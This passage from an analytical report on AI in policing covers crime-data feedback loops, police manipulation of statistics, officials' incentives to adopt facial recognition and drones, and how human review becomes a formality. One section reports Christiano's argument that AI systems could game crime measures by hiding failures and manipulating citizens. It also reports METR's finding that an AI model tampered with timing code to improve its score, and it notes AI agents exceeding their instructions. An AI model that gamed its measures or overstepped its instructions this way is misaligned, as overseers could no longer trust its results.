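The correction works only if patrols sometimes visit every district. In the 61-to-10 example they never go to B, so the force would have no discoveries from B to keep and would discard all of those from A. A force that patrols only the top-ranked places would have to reserve some patrols for places chosen at random. The method also assumes that officers find, and residents report, the same share of crime everywhere. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies by area and that their solution might fail as a result. Their model also leaves out deterrence, since each district's crime rate stays the same however many officers visit.

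Going back to older methods would not remove the loop. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found similar bias in ordinary hot-spot policing. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over several years. In some simulations the software sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias depends on the city's records.

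### Figures under pressure

The feedback loop can occur without dishonesty, but police have also falsified crime figures. The best-studied case is New York, whose police introduced a management system called CompStat in 1994. At regular meetings, senior officers hold local commanders accountable for the latest crime figures in their areas. The force later reported that serious crime had fallen by almost 80% since 1990, and police departments across the United States copied the system.

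Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014), in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, asked 1,770 retired New York officers whether they personally knew of any crime report that someone had changed to make the figures look better. Among those who retired before CompStat, 30% did, compared with 35% of those who retired between 1994 and 2001 and 56% of those who retired between 2002 and 2012. Respondents described burglaries changed to trespassing, thefts changed to lost property, and a robbery split into two lesser offences, theft and assault. One serving officer secretly recorded supervisors telling whole shifts not to take a robbery report unless the victim was willing to come to the station.

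The survey suggests that manipulation was widely known, but it can't show how much the totals changed, because it counted officers rather than altered reports. Some of what the officers knew may also have been second-hand. The timing is evidence against blaming CompStat alone, since the share of officers who knew of altered reports hardly rose in the system's first eight years. In those years, officers recalled more pressure to lower crime but also more pressure to report it accurately. After 2001, the pressure to lower crime kept rising while the pressure for accuracy fell back. Targets may do the most damage when they aren't matched by equal pressure for accuracy.

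In England and Wales, the main problem was that police failed to record crimes at all. *Crime Recording* (2014), a report by the police inspectorate HMIC, estimated that forces left out 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 26% for sexual offences and 33% for violence. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and judged 664 of them wrong, including over 200 that concerned rape. They found relatively little hard evidence of dishonest manipulation and mostly blamed poor supervision and ignorance of the rules, although several forces accepted that chasing targets had distorted their records in the past.

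If a police force leaves out 19% of reported crime every year, its trend is still correct, but the trend becomes misleading if that share changes. If reported crime stayed constant, a force that went from recording 81% of it to recording 72.5% would show a 10.5% fall, the same as Croydon's. Similarly, a force that went from recording 67% of reported violence to recording 90% would show a 34% rise, and a government that judged it by recorded crime would penalise it for recording violence more fully.

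A current dispute in Washington, D.C., shows how hard it is to settle such questions afterwards. In *Oversight Committee Releases Bombshell Report* (2025), the Republican-led House Oversight Committee accused the city's police chief of pressing commanders to manipulate crime data. According to Police1, commanders said she directed that shootings without injuries be reclassified as a lesser offence that the public figures left out. The committee's Democratic staff replied in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) that crime in the city really had fallen since 2023.

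In July 2026 the city's inspector general published *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls*. It found that in about 2013 the department had closed the independent unit that checked how officers classified crimes, and had never replaced it. The records system also lacked basic controls over who could change entries. But the inspector general did not test whether the published figures were right, so the report doesn't show which side of the committee was correct.

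### Software that pursues the figure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that AI could have an effect similar to officers deliberately relabeling a burglary, but without anyone intending it. He observes that trial and error works well for any goal that people can measure quickly. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, because a computer can try a huge number of strategies, but it helps much less with goals that are hard to measure. For example, Christiano contrasts reducing reported crimes, which is easy to measure, with actually preventing crime, which is harder to measure.

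Christiano expects the measure to become a worse guide to the goal as the systems improve. Law enforcement would reduce complaints and get people to report feeling safer, eventually by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Christiano thinks people would notice the early problems and choose better measures, which would work until the systems became too complex for people to correct.

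In the example of the two districts, ten days of patrols in A added 50 offences to the records, and ten days without patrols would have added none. If a city trained its patrol software to minimise recorded crime, and the software tried both approaches, it would learn to keep officers away from places where they find crime. Software that takes crime reports from the public could affect the total more directly. If extra questions made some callers give up, a system trained to lower the total would learn to ask more questions. This would have much the same effect as the New York supervisors' rule about robbery victims.

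Developers train the forecasting programs now in use to predict recorded crime, not to lower it. Christiano's argument concerns more capable systems with more freedom to act, and he gives no example from an existing police force.

Later tests of AI models outside policing make the argument more credible. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make programs run faster, had sometimes tampered with the code that timed them. Nobody had told the model to cheat, but it was scored on the measured time and could change the code that measured it. Patrol software normally cannot alter crime records, but software that drafts reports or suggests how to classify an offence does influence them. A force that used such software without an independent check on classification, as in Washington, might not notice if the software began to understate how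 serious offences were.

### Evidence from outside police records

Other organisations count some of the same crimes, and it is harder for the police to distort their figures. According to the Marron Institute's *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?*, the criminologist Franklin Zimring compared New York's police statistics on homicide, robbery, car theft and burglary with insurance claims, health statistics and victim surveys, and found a near-exact match.

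The pattern across crimes also suggests that most of New York's decline was real. The Society Pages, a sociology site, reports that between 1993 and 2009 homicides fell by 76%, from 1,951 to 471, and car thefts fell by 90%. Both counts are hard to manipulate, because homicides are hard to conceal and car owners need a police report to claim on their insurance. Grand larceny, which an officer can easily downgrade by recording a lower value for the stolen goods, fell by only about 55%. If manipulation had produced most of the decline, larceny should have fallen the most.

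Assault may be an exception. Eterno and colleagues point out that visits to New York emergency rooms for assault rose by 90% between 1999 and 2006, from 25,181 to 47,779, while the police reported a substantial decline. Assault was not among the four crimes that Zimring checked, so his findings could be right even if the critics are right about assault. But the hospital figures probably leave out many serious cases, since they show only 514 visits for firearm assaults in 2006, in a city that still had several hundred homicides a year. Visits can also rise because more people seek treatment or because hospitals change how they code injuries.

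| Measure | What it can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide counts | Whether killings rose or fell | Other crimes; small areas, where homicides are rare |
| Victim surveys | Crime against people and households, including crime they never reported | Homicide, crimes against shops, most small areas |
| Hospital data | Violence that leads to treatment, whether or not the victim told the police | Theft, threats and untreated injuries |
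| Insurance claims | Car theft and some burglary | Violence and uninsured losses |

Even homicide counts depend on definitions. The inspector general's report gives two totals for Washington in 2025, 126 from the city's police and 116 from the FBI's national system, and says both are correct under their own rules. Anyone who compared a police total for one year with an FBI total for the next could therefore find an 8% fall even if the number of killings had not changed. Counts also vary by chance. In a city with about 100 homicides a year, the number can easily change by 20% with no change in the underlying risk.

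Victim surveys include crimes that were never reported to the police, but they need very many respondents. If 50 people out of 1,000 say they were victims of theft, a 10% fall means five fewer victims, which could easily be due to chance. Surveys are also a poor test of whether police are manipulating crime records because, as Eterno and colleagues note, someone who reported a robbery will rarely know whether the police recorded it as one.

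These limits matter most for the kind of trial that officials now cite. Croydon town centre has too few homicides, and too few residents in any national survey, for either measure to show a 10% change in crime over six months. Hospital and ambulance records could show whether fewer people were injured in assaults there, and shops' records of stock losses could show whether shoplifting fell.

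## Why officials adopt AI policing

Nobody has shown that the cameras in Croydon lowered crime, but the police and the government cited them as a success and went ahead with more. Officials don't need proof that a tool works to find it worth having. A police chief, mayor or minister also considers what the decision will do for their own standing. In a simple model of the choice, the official adopts the tool if

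G + qB > C + rM

Here G is the reward the official expects for lower crime. q is the chance of a shocking crime that the tool might have prevented, and B is the blame the official would then face for not having it. C is the price of the tool. r is the chance that misuse of the tool comes to light during the official's term, and M is the damage to the official if it does.

Take some invented values: G = 3, q = 0.2, B = 10, C = 2, r = 0.1 and M = 20. The left side is 3 + 2 = 5 and the right side is 2 + 2 = 4, so the official adopts. If r is 0.3 instead, the right side rises to 8 and the official refuses. The decision flips at r = 0.15.

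The time an official has left in office can therefore determine whether they adopt the tool. If misuse has a 5% chance of coming to light each year, r is about 10% for an official with two years left and about 30% for one with seven. With the other values unchanged, only the official with two years left adopts the tool.

The official may also adopt a tool that does not reduce crime (G = 0). If a company supplies the tool free (C = 0), the official adopts it whenever r is below 0.1, solely for protection against blame.

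M covers only harm to the official, so it leaves out the harm to an innocent person jailed on a false match if nobody outside the police finds out. This is a cynical way to model officials, since plenty of officers simply want to catch rapists, but G can include that wish.

### Credit for lower crime

Politicians behave as if voters care about crime. Steven Levitt, in *Using Electoral Cycles in Police Hiring to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime* (1997), found that police forces in large American cities grew disproportionately in years with elections for mayor or governor. Voters do seem to respond to crime. Arnold and Carnes, in *Holding Mayors Accountable* (2012), analysed 150 opinion surveys in New York and found that approval of the mayor moved with crime as well as the economy.

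The best causal evidence concerns voters punishing governments for rising crime. In 2006 Italy released more than 20,000 prisoners early, on condition that anyone who reoffended within five years would also serve the rest of the old sentence. Prisoners with little time left to serve therefore had less to lose by reoffending. *The Political Cost of Being Soft on Crime* (Drago, Galbiati and Sobbrio, 2020) found that the governing coalition did worse at the next election in municipalities where more of the released prisoners had little time left to serve.

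Voters may judge officials mainly on recent crime. In research on Mexican municipal elections, the political scientist John Marshall found that voters punished the governing party for homicides just before an election but paid little attention to the longer-run homicide rate.

Voters do not always reward officials when crime falls. In March 2024 about 54% of San Francisco voters approved a measure, sponsored by Mayor London Breed, that let police use drones and cameras with less oversight. Crime fell sharply that year, and homicides reached their lowest level in some sixty years, but Breed lost her bid for re-election in November. Voters had other complaints, including homelessness and open drug use, and many may not have noticed that crime had fallen. The Pew Research Center reviewed 27 Gallup surveys conducted since 1993 and found that in 23 of them at least 60% of Americans said crime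 had risen nationally over the past year, although it fell in most of those years.

Arrests are easier to publicise than a falling crime rate, because each one involves a specific person and offence. The Home Office's November announcement mentioned that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival had used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and had arrested seven (8%) for breaching their conditions. Biometric Update's *Head of Met Police makes case for LFR to stay ahead* reports that the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, has put the share of registered sex offenders found in breach at one in three across the force's operations since 2024. A minister can announce either figure whether or not crime has fallen.

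Officials can also claim credit for a fall in crime when nobody knows what caused it. *Washington, D.C.'s crime decline and its lessons for American policing* (Battistin, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) describes how each American political camp explains the recent national fall. Establishment Democrats credit federal spending under President Biden, progressives credit community violence prevention, and Republicans credit the federal officers sent into cities. Battistin and colleagues consider all of these explanations inconclusive. A police chief who had bought cameras in 2024 could likewise credit the cameras.

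The Met's commissioner is appointed, so the reward for lower crime comes from the home secretary and the mayor of London, who face voters. In Sussex, the elected police and crime commissioner, Katy Bourne, has said that offences fell by nearly 10% in areas where police used live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. The deployments were part of a campaign that also increased patrols.

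### Blame for not having the tool

In April 2022 a gunman shot ten people on a subway train in Brooklyn, where cameras at the station had not been working properly. New York's mayor, Eric Adams, said the city would look into weapon detectors for the subway. He announced a trial of AI-based scanners in March 2024, days after someone killed a passenger by pushing them in front of a train. Gun scanners could not have prevented that killing. The city ran the trial that summer, and its 2,749 scans found 12 knives and no guns and produced 118 false alarms.

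On 1 August 2024, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised wider use of facial recognition to help police track rioters who travelled between towns. The riots had begun after a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport three days earlier, a crime on which the technology had no obvious bearing.

These cases fit the blame term, but they don't prove that fear of blame drove the decisions. Adams had been interested in weapon scanners for two years before the trial, so the killing may have affected the timing more than the choice. Another assumption in the model is that owning the tool protects the official. A mayor who has bought cameras can still take the blame when they miss someone or, as in Brooklyn, are broken.

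### Price, staff and sales

Officials compare the cost of AI with the cost of staff, and many forces are short of staff. In 2025 the Met announced that it would lose 1,400 officers and 300 other staff. It also planned to roughly double its use of live facial recognition, to ten deployments a week, according to GB News' *Met Police to double use of facial recognition*. Westminster Extra's *Rights fears as Met ramps up tech use* reports that Rowley said the force was getting "smaller but more capable".

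AI can save police time, but less than the reported figures seem to suggest. The Metropolitan Police's *Met to announce ambitious plans to scale drones, LFR and AI* credits AI with saving 454 officer days, or about 20 per investigation, across 23 major investigations that involved more than 16,000 hours of CCTV. Watching all that footage at normal speed would take an officer at least 2,000 eight-hour days, so either the software saved less than a quarter of the work or detectives would never have watched most of it.

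A shortage of police officers gives a city a reason to want AI, but AI isn't the only way to cope with one. Washington's police force shrank from about 4,000 officers in 2013 to 3,144 in early 2026, despite a $25,000 hiring bonus and a 13% pay rise. Overtime cost $130 million in the latest financial year, about a quarter of the department's budget. Crime still fell sharply after 2023, and Battistin and colleagues attribute much of the drop to changes in what officers did, such as serving more warrants and carrying out more drug sweeps.

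Companies lower the price further, at least at first. Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of photographs taken from the internet, gave free trials to individual officers. BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that people at more than 1,800 public agencies had tried it, in some cases without their superiors' knowledge. Palantir, a data analysis company, supplied New Orleans with predictive software at no charge from 2012, and members of the city council later said they had not known about it. A free tool does not have to appear in the budget, where elected officials would normally notice it.

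PredPol offered some police departments a discount in return for testimonials and referrals to other departments. Chiefs who accepted had a reason to praise the software before anyone had evaluated it. In *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026), computer scientist Cris Moore says sellers push technology that produces evidence with an "aggression" that makes it hard for the legal community to keep up.

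A neighbour's decision to adopt AI policing can also influence officials. Marco Gonzalez-Navarro's *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013) describes what happened when Ford fitted a tracking device to some new cars in certain Mexican states. Thefts of those cars fell steeply there, but thefts of the same models rose in states without the device. If plate readers have a similar effect, a town that refuses them could attract car thieves from neighbouring towns that use them. Places can also benefit from cameras they have not adopted, as in Croydon, where 39% of the offences behind the arrests had taken place outside the borough.

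### Britain in 2025 and 2026

Until 2025, only the Met, South Wales Police and Essex Police had used live facial recognition on any scale. That August the Home Office announced ten camera vans for seven more forces, including Greater Manchester and West Yorkshire. The Croydon pilot began two months later, so its results cannot have prompted this first national expansion. Arrests by the first three forces probably did more to persuade ministers.

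Central funding keeps the cost to local forces low. The Home Office spent £12.6 million on facial recognition in one year and planned to spend £6.6 million in the next, according to the government's *Government pledges to ramp up facial recognition and biometrics* (2025). Police forces in England and Wales receive more than £17 billion a year, so £12.6 million is less than 0.1% of their funding.

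In January 2026 the government announced PoliceAI, a national body to help forces test and adopt AI, with £115 million over three years. Ministers expect the tools to free six million hours of police time a year, the equivalent of 3,000 officers. PoliceAI's director, Al Murray, has described facial recognition as one of several "proven capabilities" and has also called for strong safeguards. Because PoliceAI is responsible for both testing the technology and spreading its use, its two roles will conflict if a popular tool does badly in a test.

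More police forces have continued to start using facial recognition. Cambridgeshire Police scanned 56,000 faces in Peterborough during their first operations with it (Elworthy, 2026, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*).

In June 2026, Rowley cited the Croydon figures when he announced the plan for fixed cameras in London's West End. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that cameras are due on Oxford Street in December. The police can move them as crime patterns change, and the force wants to speed up installation across London from 2027. Westminster's council and the New West End Company, which represents local businesses, both back the plan. The company is discussing with the Metropolitan Police how to fund it, and if businesses pay, the force's own C falls again.

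Camera vans scanned more than a million faces in Westminster in 2025, leading to 147 arrests, according to Biometric Update. That is at least 6,800 faces per arrest, about two and a half times as many as in Croydon.

Rowley argues for more police technology in general, not only facial recognition. He says that criminals adopt new tools without having to worry about procurement or data protection, and that police who cannot keep pace will fail. In his view, politicians' fixation on officer numbers has protected the budget for pay while governments repeatedly cut the budget for equipment. He says the Met spends about £6,000 per person on technology and data, compared with more than £13,000 at the best-funded government agencies. However, an agency that mostly processes claims or tax returns may need more computing per employee than a police force does.

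He also thinks the police should not have to wait for a new law each time technology advances, and would prefer general principles with strong oversight. He points out that fingerprints and body cameras were also controversial at first. Akiko Hart, director of the campaign group Liberty, disagrees. She told Foot in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* that the Met should pause its use of the technology until Parliament has legislated.

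The Met has expanded its drone programme even faster. It began with a pilot in Islington in October 2025. By June 2026 it had nine drones at three sites, attending around 200 incidents a week with an average response time of under two minutes. Rowley wants drones to cover every London borough by mid-2027. The Metropolitan Police announcement does not report whether the drones reduced crime, so the force was willing to expand the programme based on response times.

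### What the British public thinks

Polls show clear support for police use of facial recognition, but the size of the majority depends on the question.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office research, published December 2025 | Is it at least sometimes acceptable for police to use live facial recognition to find suspects? | 88% yes |
| Home Office survey, January 2025 | Do you support police facial recognition to some degree? | 64% support, 11% oppose |
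| Polling cited by the Met, June 2026 | Do Londoners support its use of live facial recognition? | About 80% |
| Opinium poll of Londoners, 2026 | Do you support some police use of facial recognition? | 70% |

People can find something "sometimes acceptable" without supporting it, which may explain much of the gap between the two Home Office figures. The Met did not name the pollster or give the question wording for its 80% figure.

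In the Opinium poll, two-thirds of Londoners also feared that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people, 62% were concerned about how police store images of faces, and half saw a risk of racial bias. More than half said police should use the technology only where there is a clear public benefit and strong safeguards, and 72% wanted the public to have a say. Jaffer reports that the company that commissioned the poll sells facial verification and advertises its respect for privacy. The company therefore had an interest in finding that people accept the technology but worry about how others use it. But the government's own consultation also found strong support and a wish for more safeguards.

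These results make adoption fairly safe for an official. Big Brother Watch's petition against the Met's use of live facial recognition gathered fewer than 54,000 signatures in five years, in a city of nine million people. But none of the polls asked whether people would choose a mayor or a government because of its cameras, so they are better evidence of the small political risk of adopting than of the size of G.

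### Drones in the United States

American police need a waiver from the FAA to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight, which they must do to send one across a city from a desk. The agency simplified the process in April 2025. Before then, it had issued 976 of these waivers for emergency-response drones since the first programme began in 2018, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026). By February 2026, more than 1,000 police, fire and other public safety agencies had obtained one under the new process, and the pace had risen from about 11 waivers a month to about 100.

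The most likely reason for the jump is that adoption became easier, which in the model is a fall in C. No new evidence on crime appeared in April 2025 that could explain it. The figures overstate how many drones are flying, because a waiver only permits a drone programme, and many agencies have yet to start one.

Drone sellers have a strong interest in turning those permissions into contracts. Axon has told investors that its emergency-response drone business is among its fastest-growing. Police and suppliers usually describe using drones for dangerous calls, such as those about armed suspects, where an aerial view could protect officers and bystanders. But in Chula Vista, California, an analysis by Government Technology found that drones often went to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music. A fleet bought for rare emergencies is available every day, and using it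 for minor calls makes the cost per flight look better.

### Opposition, lawsuits and refusal

The consequences of misuse can deter officials only if someone discovers the misuse and the officials suffer for it. In Britain, officials have sometimes suffered little after misuse was discovered. Journalists at Liberty Investigates found that police had put hundreds of children, some as young as 12, on watchlists for live facial recognition. According to Liberty, the police could not say exactly how many children were listed or why. Some may have been missing children whom officers wanted to protect. The government and the Met continued to expand the use of the technology.

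Lawsuits have had limited effect so far. In April 2026 the High Court ruled that the Met's policy on live facial recognition was compatible with human rights law, rejecting a challenge by Big Brother Watch's director, Silkie Carlo, and an anti-knife-crime community worker. The claimants plan to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras*. If the ruling stands, other forces will be able to adopt the technology with less legal risk by copying a policy that a court has approved.

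Opponents also cite a man police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match, SC Media reports. The Met says no false alert from its live cameras has ever led to an arrest. Both can be true if the match came from a search of stored photographs after a crime.

Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 in 2024 because its police had arrested him based on a wrong facial recognition match. That is a small sum for a large city, and far less than Chicago was paying each year for gunshot sensors. The settlement's other terms probably mattered more to the police, since they bar officers from arresting anyone based on a match alone.

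Some politicians refuse the tools and still win or keep office. Brandon Johnson promised to end Chicago's gunshot-sensor contract, won the 2023 election for mayor and later let the contract lapse. His victory had many causes, but the promise evidently did not prevent it. In October 2026 Jen Metzger, the elected executive of Ulster County, New York, barred county agencies from deploying Flock's plate readers.

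Residents who object to a contract at council meetings make it politically riskier for officials to sign. This requires that residents be free to object, and Crow's Nest reports that an intelligence-sharing centre in Orange County told police to monitor people who opposed Flock.

### El Salvador

El Salvador is the most common example in arguments about trading freedom for safety, though its fall in homicides had nothing to do with AI. The country had 6,656 homicides in 2015, more than 100 for every 100,000 people. It had 1,147 in 2021, 154 in 2023 and 114 in 2024, when the rate was about two per 100,000. The official count leaves out some deaths, including people killed by the security forces and bodies found in hidden graves, but these are far too few to explain the fall.

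In March 2022 gangs in El Salvador killed 87 people in three days. President Nayib Bukele asked the Legislative Assembly, which his party controlled, for a state of exception, and it agreed at once. Police could hold people for 15 days without charge instead of three, did not have to tell them why, and could intercept communications without a warrant. These powers were meant to last 30 days, but the Assembly has renewed them repeatedly. By late 2025 the authorities had arrested around 90,000 people in a country of about six million, and human rights groups had counted more than 400 deaths in custody.

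The government relied on soldiers, mass arrests and enormous prisons; AI did not cause the fall in crime. About half of the decline from the 2015 peak came before Bukele took office in 2019, and more than four-fifths came before the state of exception. Secret negotiations with the gangs, over which the US Treasury sanctioned two Salvadoran officials in 2021, may explain part of the fall between 2019 and 2022. But the crackdown broke the gangs' hold on neighbourhoods where they had extorted money and decided who could come and go.

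Voters rewarded Bukele with nearly 85% of the vote in February 2024, and his party took 54 of the 60 seats in the Assembly. The constitution prohibited consecutive terms, but judges his party installed in 2021 had ruled that he could run again. In July 2025 the Assembly abolished presidential term limits, lengthened the term from five years to six and brought the next election forward to 2027.

The 2024 result is good evidence that a large majority will let a leader concentrate power if they credit him with ending extreme violence. Voters knew about the arrests and the constitutional objection, and re-elected Bukele anyway. The 2025 change is weaker evidence, because the Assembly passed it without a referendum. Approval is also hard to measure where people are wary of speaking. In a 2025 poll by Iudop, the survey institute of the Central American University in San Salvador, about six in ten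 respondents thought critics of the government were likely to suffer for their criticism.

El Salvador's experience does not show that the public in London or Chicago would make the same bargain. Homicide there fell by about nine-tenths in two years, after an earlier decline, whereas the best estimates for AI policing are reductions of a few per cent across a district. Salvadoran citizens also lost control to a president and his security forces, and officials did not give up any to machines.

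Voters may reward toughness on crime even when the results don't last, as Ecuador's 2025 election suggests. President Daniel Noboa declared an "internal armed conflict" against gangs in January 2024 and sent in the army. Homicides fell that year, then rose so sharply that early 2025 was the deadliest start to a year on record. Noboa won re-election that April with about 56% of the vote, but in November voters rejected his proposal for an assembly to rewrite the constitution.

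## How decisions pass from officers to machines

A police force can buy an AI system without giving up any decisions. In Croydon, software searched the crowd, but officers compared the pictures and chose whether to approach. Whether people stop making the decisions depends on what a force lets its software do, and on whether the people meant to check it have the time and information to do so.

### A scale of delegation

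| Step | What the software does | Police use | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieves | Finds the records an officer asks for | Looking up where a known car has been | Chooses whom to look for, and why |
| Alerts | Watches for people or cars on a list | Live facial recognition; number-plate alerts | Writes the list and decides whether to stop anyone |
| Ranks | Puts places or people in order of estimated risk | Place-based prediction | Decides how far down the ranking to go, and what to do |
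| Recommends | Proposes a particular decision or text | Drafted police reports | Accepts, changes or rejects it |
| Acts unless stopped | Does the task while someone watches | Drones that fly themselves, up to four per pilot | Notices a problem in time and intervenes |
| Acts alone | Does the task with nobody watching | The most automated speeding fines | Hears an appeal, if the driver makes one |

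The scale measures how much a person does before the police act, not how much harm a mistake causes. A mistaken speeding fine usually matters much less than a mistaken arrest that began with an alert. A system can move down the table without a new contract or rule. If officers sign reports the software drafted without reading them, the software is in effect acting alone, whatever the force's policy requires.

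Police have delegated more decisions to machines in traffic enforcement than in any other area. A camera measures a car's speed, software reads the plate, and a computer finds the registered keeper and sends the fine. In many places an employee checks the picture first, but the most automated systems skip this check and rely on drivers to appeal. Skipping it is easier to defend for speeding than for most offences, because the rule is precise and a refund corrects most mistakes.

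Identifying people this way is riskier. In 2018 a system in the Chinese city of Ningbo displayed the faces of jaywalkers on a public screen. It showed the businesswoman Dong Mingzhu by mistake, because the camera had caught her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus.

### From looking up a car to suspecting one

When British police get an alert about a car on a watchlist, or search their number-plate records for a particular car, a person has already judged it suspicious.

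Police are now testing a "find and profile" app for the number-plate camera network. According to Wilding and Hymas, in *Police given AI tech to track ‘suspicious’ car journeys*, the app uses machine learning to pick out journeys that may be linked to "county lines" gangs, which move drugs around the country by road. Officers then decide whether to stop the cars it selects. The app moves the network from alerting to somewhere between ranking and recommending, without new cameras.

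Three of the nine regional organised crime units in England and Wales have the app. Police documents describe plans to extend it nationally and suggest using it for other types of crime. Chris Todd, the chief constable responsible for police data, says the project is a small trial that has an ethics panel, uses a very small subset of the records and is not connected to the national system. But according to a police assessment, the project may collect millions of registrations.

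How much the officer's decision matters depends on the app's error rate, which is not in the police statements quoted by Wilding and Hymas. Suppose the app examines a million cars, of which gangs use 500. If it flags 80% of the gang cars and 1% of the rest, it flags 400 gang cars and about 10,000 others, so fewer than 4% of its flags are right. If it flags only 0.01% of the rest, it flags about 100 innocent cars, and 80% of its flags are right. Stopping every flagged car would be indefensible in the first case but reasonable in the second.

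American police can already buy similar tools. Flock's OS Investigate lets officers search for people by their movements, without starting from a license plate, a name or a crime, according to *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a WIRED investigation. The ACLU objects that police can now use people's movements to decide whom to suspect, rather than just looking up the movements of existing suspects.

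In 2025, an officer stopped Grace Knowles, a driver from Virginia, on her way from Louisiana to Florida, according to an ACLU account retold in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026). The officer first told her she had spent too long in the left lane. By her account, he later said that a scan of her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns", and he showed her a map of where cameras had recorded her car. One driver's story can't establish how often this happens. But if her account is accurate, the officer gave a traffic offence as the reason for the stop, and a court reviewing it might never have learned that software prompted it.

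### Drafted reports and self-flying drones

A police report is often the only written record of an arrest. Prosecutors use it when they decide on charges, and officers rely on it when they testify months later, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* (2026) explains. The paper adds that some vendors claim their software cuts the time spent on reports by 80% to 90%. If so, a report that used to take an hour would take 6 to 12 minutes, including checking the draft.

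Independent evidence shows less benefit. In a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, found that Draft One did not make officers significantly faster. Officers may have spent the time they saved correcting the drafts, as they are supposed to. But a force that bought the software to save time would be disappointed, and the easiest way to save more time is to check the drafts less.

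Some errors are easy to catch. In Heber City, Utah, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because a Disney film was playing in the background. An officer who had spoken to six people in one night would find it harder to notice a remark attributed to the wrong person.

Police have delegated the flying of drones to software. In some systems, including New York's, drones wait in charging boxes on rooftops. When a call comes in, the box opens and the drone flies a pre-programmed route to it. Until recently the FAA expected one pilot for each drone flying out of sight. By March 2026 it had allowed 14 American organisations, including the police in New York and San Francisco, to let one pilot run up to four, according to DroneXL (2026). The software chooses the routes and brings a drone back when its battery runs low. The pilot can take over any one drone with a click,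 or order all of them to pause or land.

Police automate drone flying to limit the staff it requires. Las Vegas police logged over 10,000 drone flights in 2025 from a network that had grown to 13 rooftop sites. If each flight lasted 20 minutes, that is about nine hours of flying a day citywide, so a pilot at every site would be idle most of the time. Skydio, the manufacturer, advertises in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* that programmes can grow without a proportional increase in staff. EFF describes the change as a shift from human-operated surveillance to autonomous drones, which is a fair description of the flying, although staff generally still choose which calls the drones are sent to.

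### Dubai's target

The most ambitious published target comes from the United Arab Emirates. In June 2026, a new AI council at Dubai Police reviewed a target of converting 50% of "government processes" into "intelligent, self‑executing operations", according to Emirates 24|7's *Dubai Police maps out AI‑driven digital transformation plan* (2026). The wording does not support reading this as a plan to automate half of police decisions.

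The figure matches a national target. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes a plan to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents, which are software that carries out a series of actions on its own, within two years. The plan covers ministries and federal entities but does not mention the police, and Dubai Police belongs to the emirate's government. A "process" can also be almost anything, so a force could reach 50% by automating certificates for lost property while leaving every arrest to officers.

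The automation Dubai Police has deployed is modest. *Dubai Police deploys 36 robots as AI expands across operations* (Borbon, 2026) reports 36 "RPA robots", which are robotic process automation programs that perform routine office tasks for policing and administration. But the council also discussed speeding up the automation of "police and field operations", and the force's ideas for 2040 include autonomous patrols and AI-driven investigations, according to Emirates 24|7 (2026), in *Dubai Police outline 10 emerging AI opportunities to shape policing by 2040*.

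The incentives may matter more than the percentage. Under the federal plan, the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the technology. In the earlier model of an official's choice, this is a reward for adopting the technology whether or not the service improves.

AI agents have sometimes exceeded their instructions in 2026, so a police force that delegates authority to one needs technical limits on its actions as well as instructions.

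### How a human decision becomes a formality

Most police policies require a person to approve what the software proposes. Whether the approval means anything depends partly on how much time the reviewer has for each alert. A reviewer who needs two minutes per alert can check 240 in an eight-hour shift without breaks. If the system produces 1,200 alerts in that shift, a single reviewer has only 24 seconds for each, and the force would need five reviewers to keep to two minutes.

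A reviewer could instead check 240 alerts properly and approve the other 960 without examining them. All 1,200 would still have human approval, but if 5% of the alerts are wrong, about 48 of the 60 errors would go unexamined.

British police using live facial recognition still have plenty of time to check its matches themselves. Croydon's 173 arrests came from 24 operations, or about seven per operation, so officers had time to compare the photographs. Number plate cameras could produce far more matches to check. If software flagged just one in 100,000 of their 100 million daily reads, it would produce 1,000 flags a day.

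Reviewers also need something to check the machine's output against. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again, and its rating influences how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the rating, but The New York Times reported in 2024 that they accept it about 95% of the time. The newspaper also cited a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed, 55 of whom it had rated at negligible or low risk.

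The 95% agreement rate does not prove that the check is a formality, because officers who checked carefully would also agree that often with a system that was usually right. A police force could test its officers by slipping known false matches into the alerts and counting how many they reject. Airport security tests screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of harmless bags and counting how many they catch.

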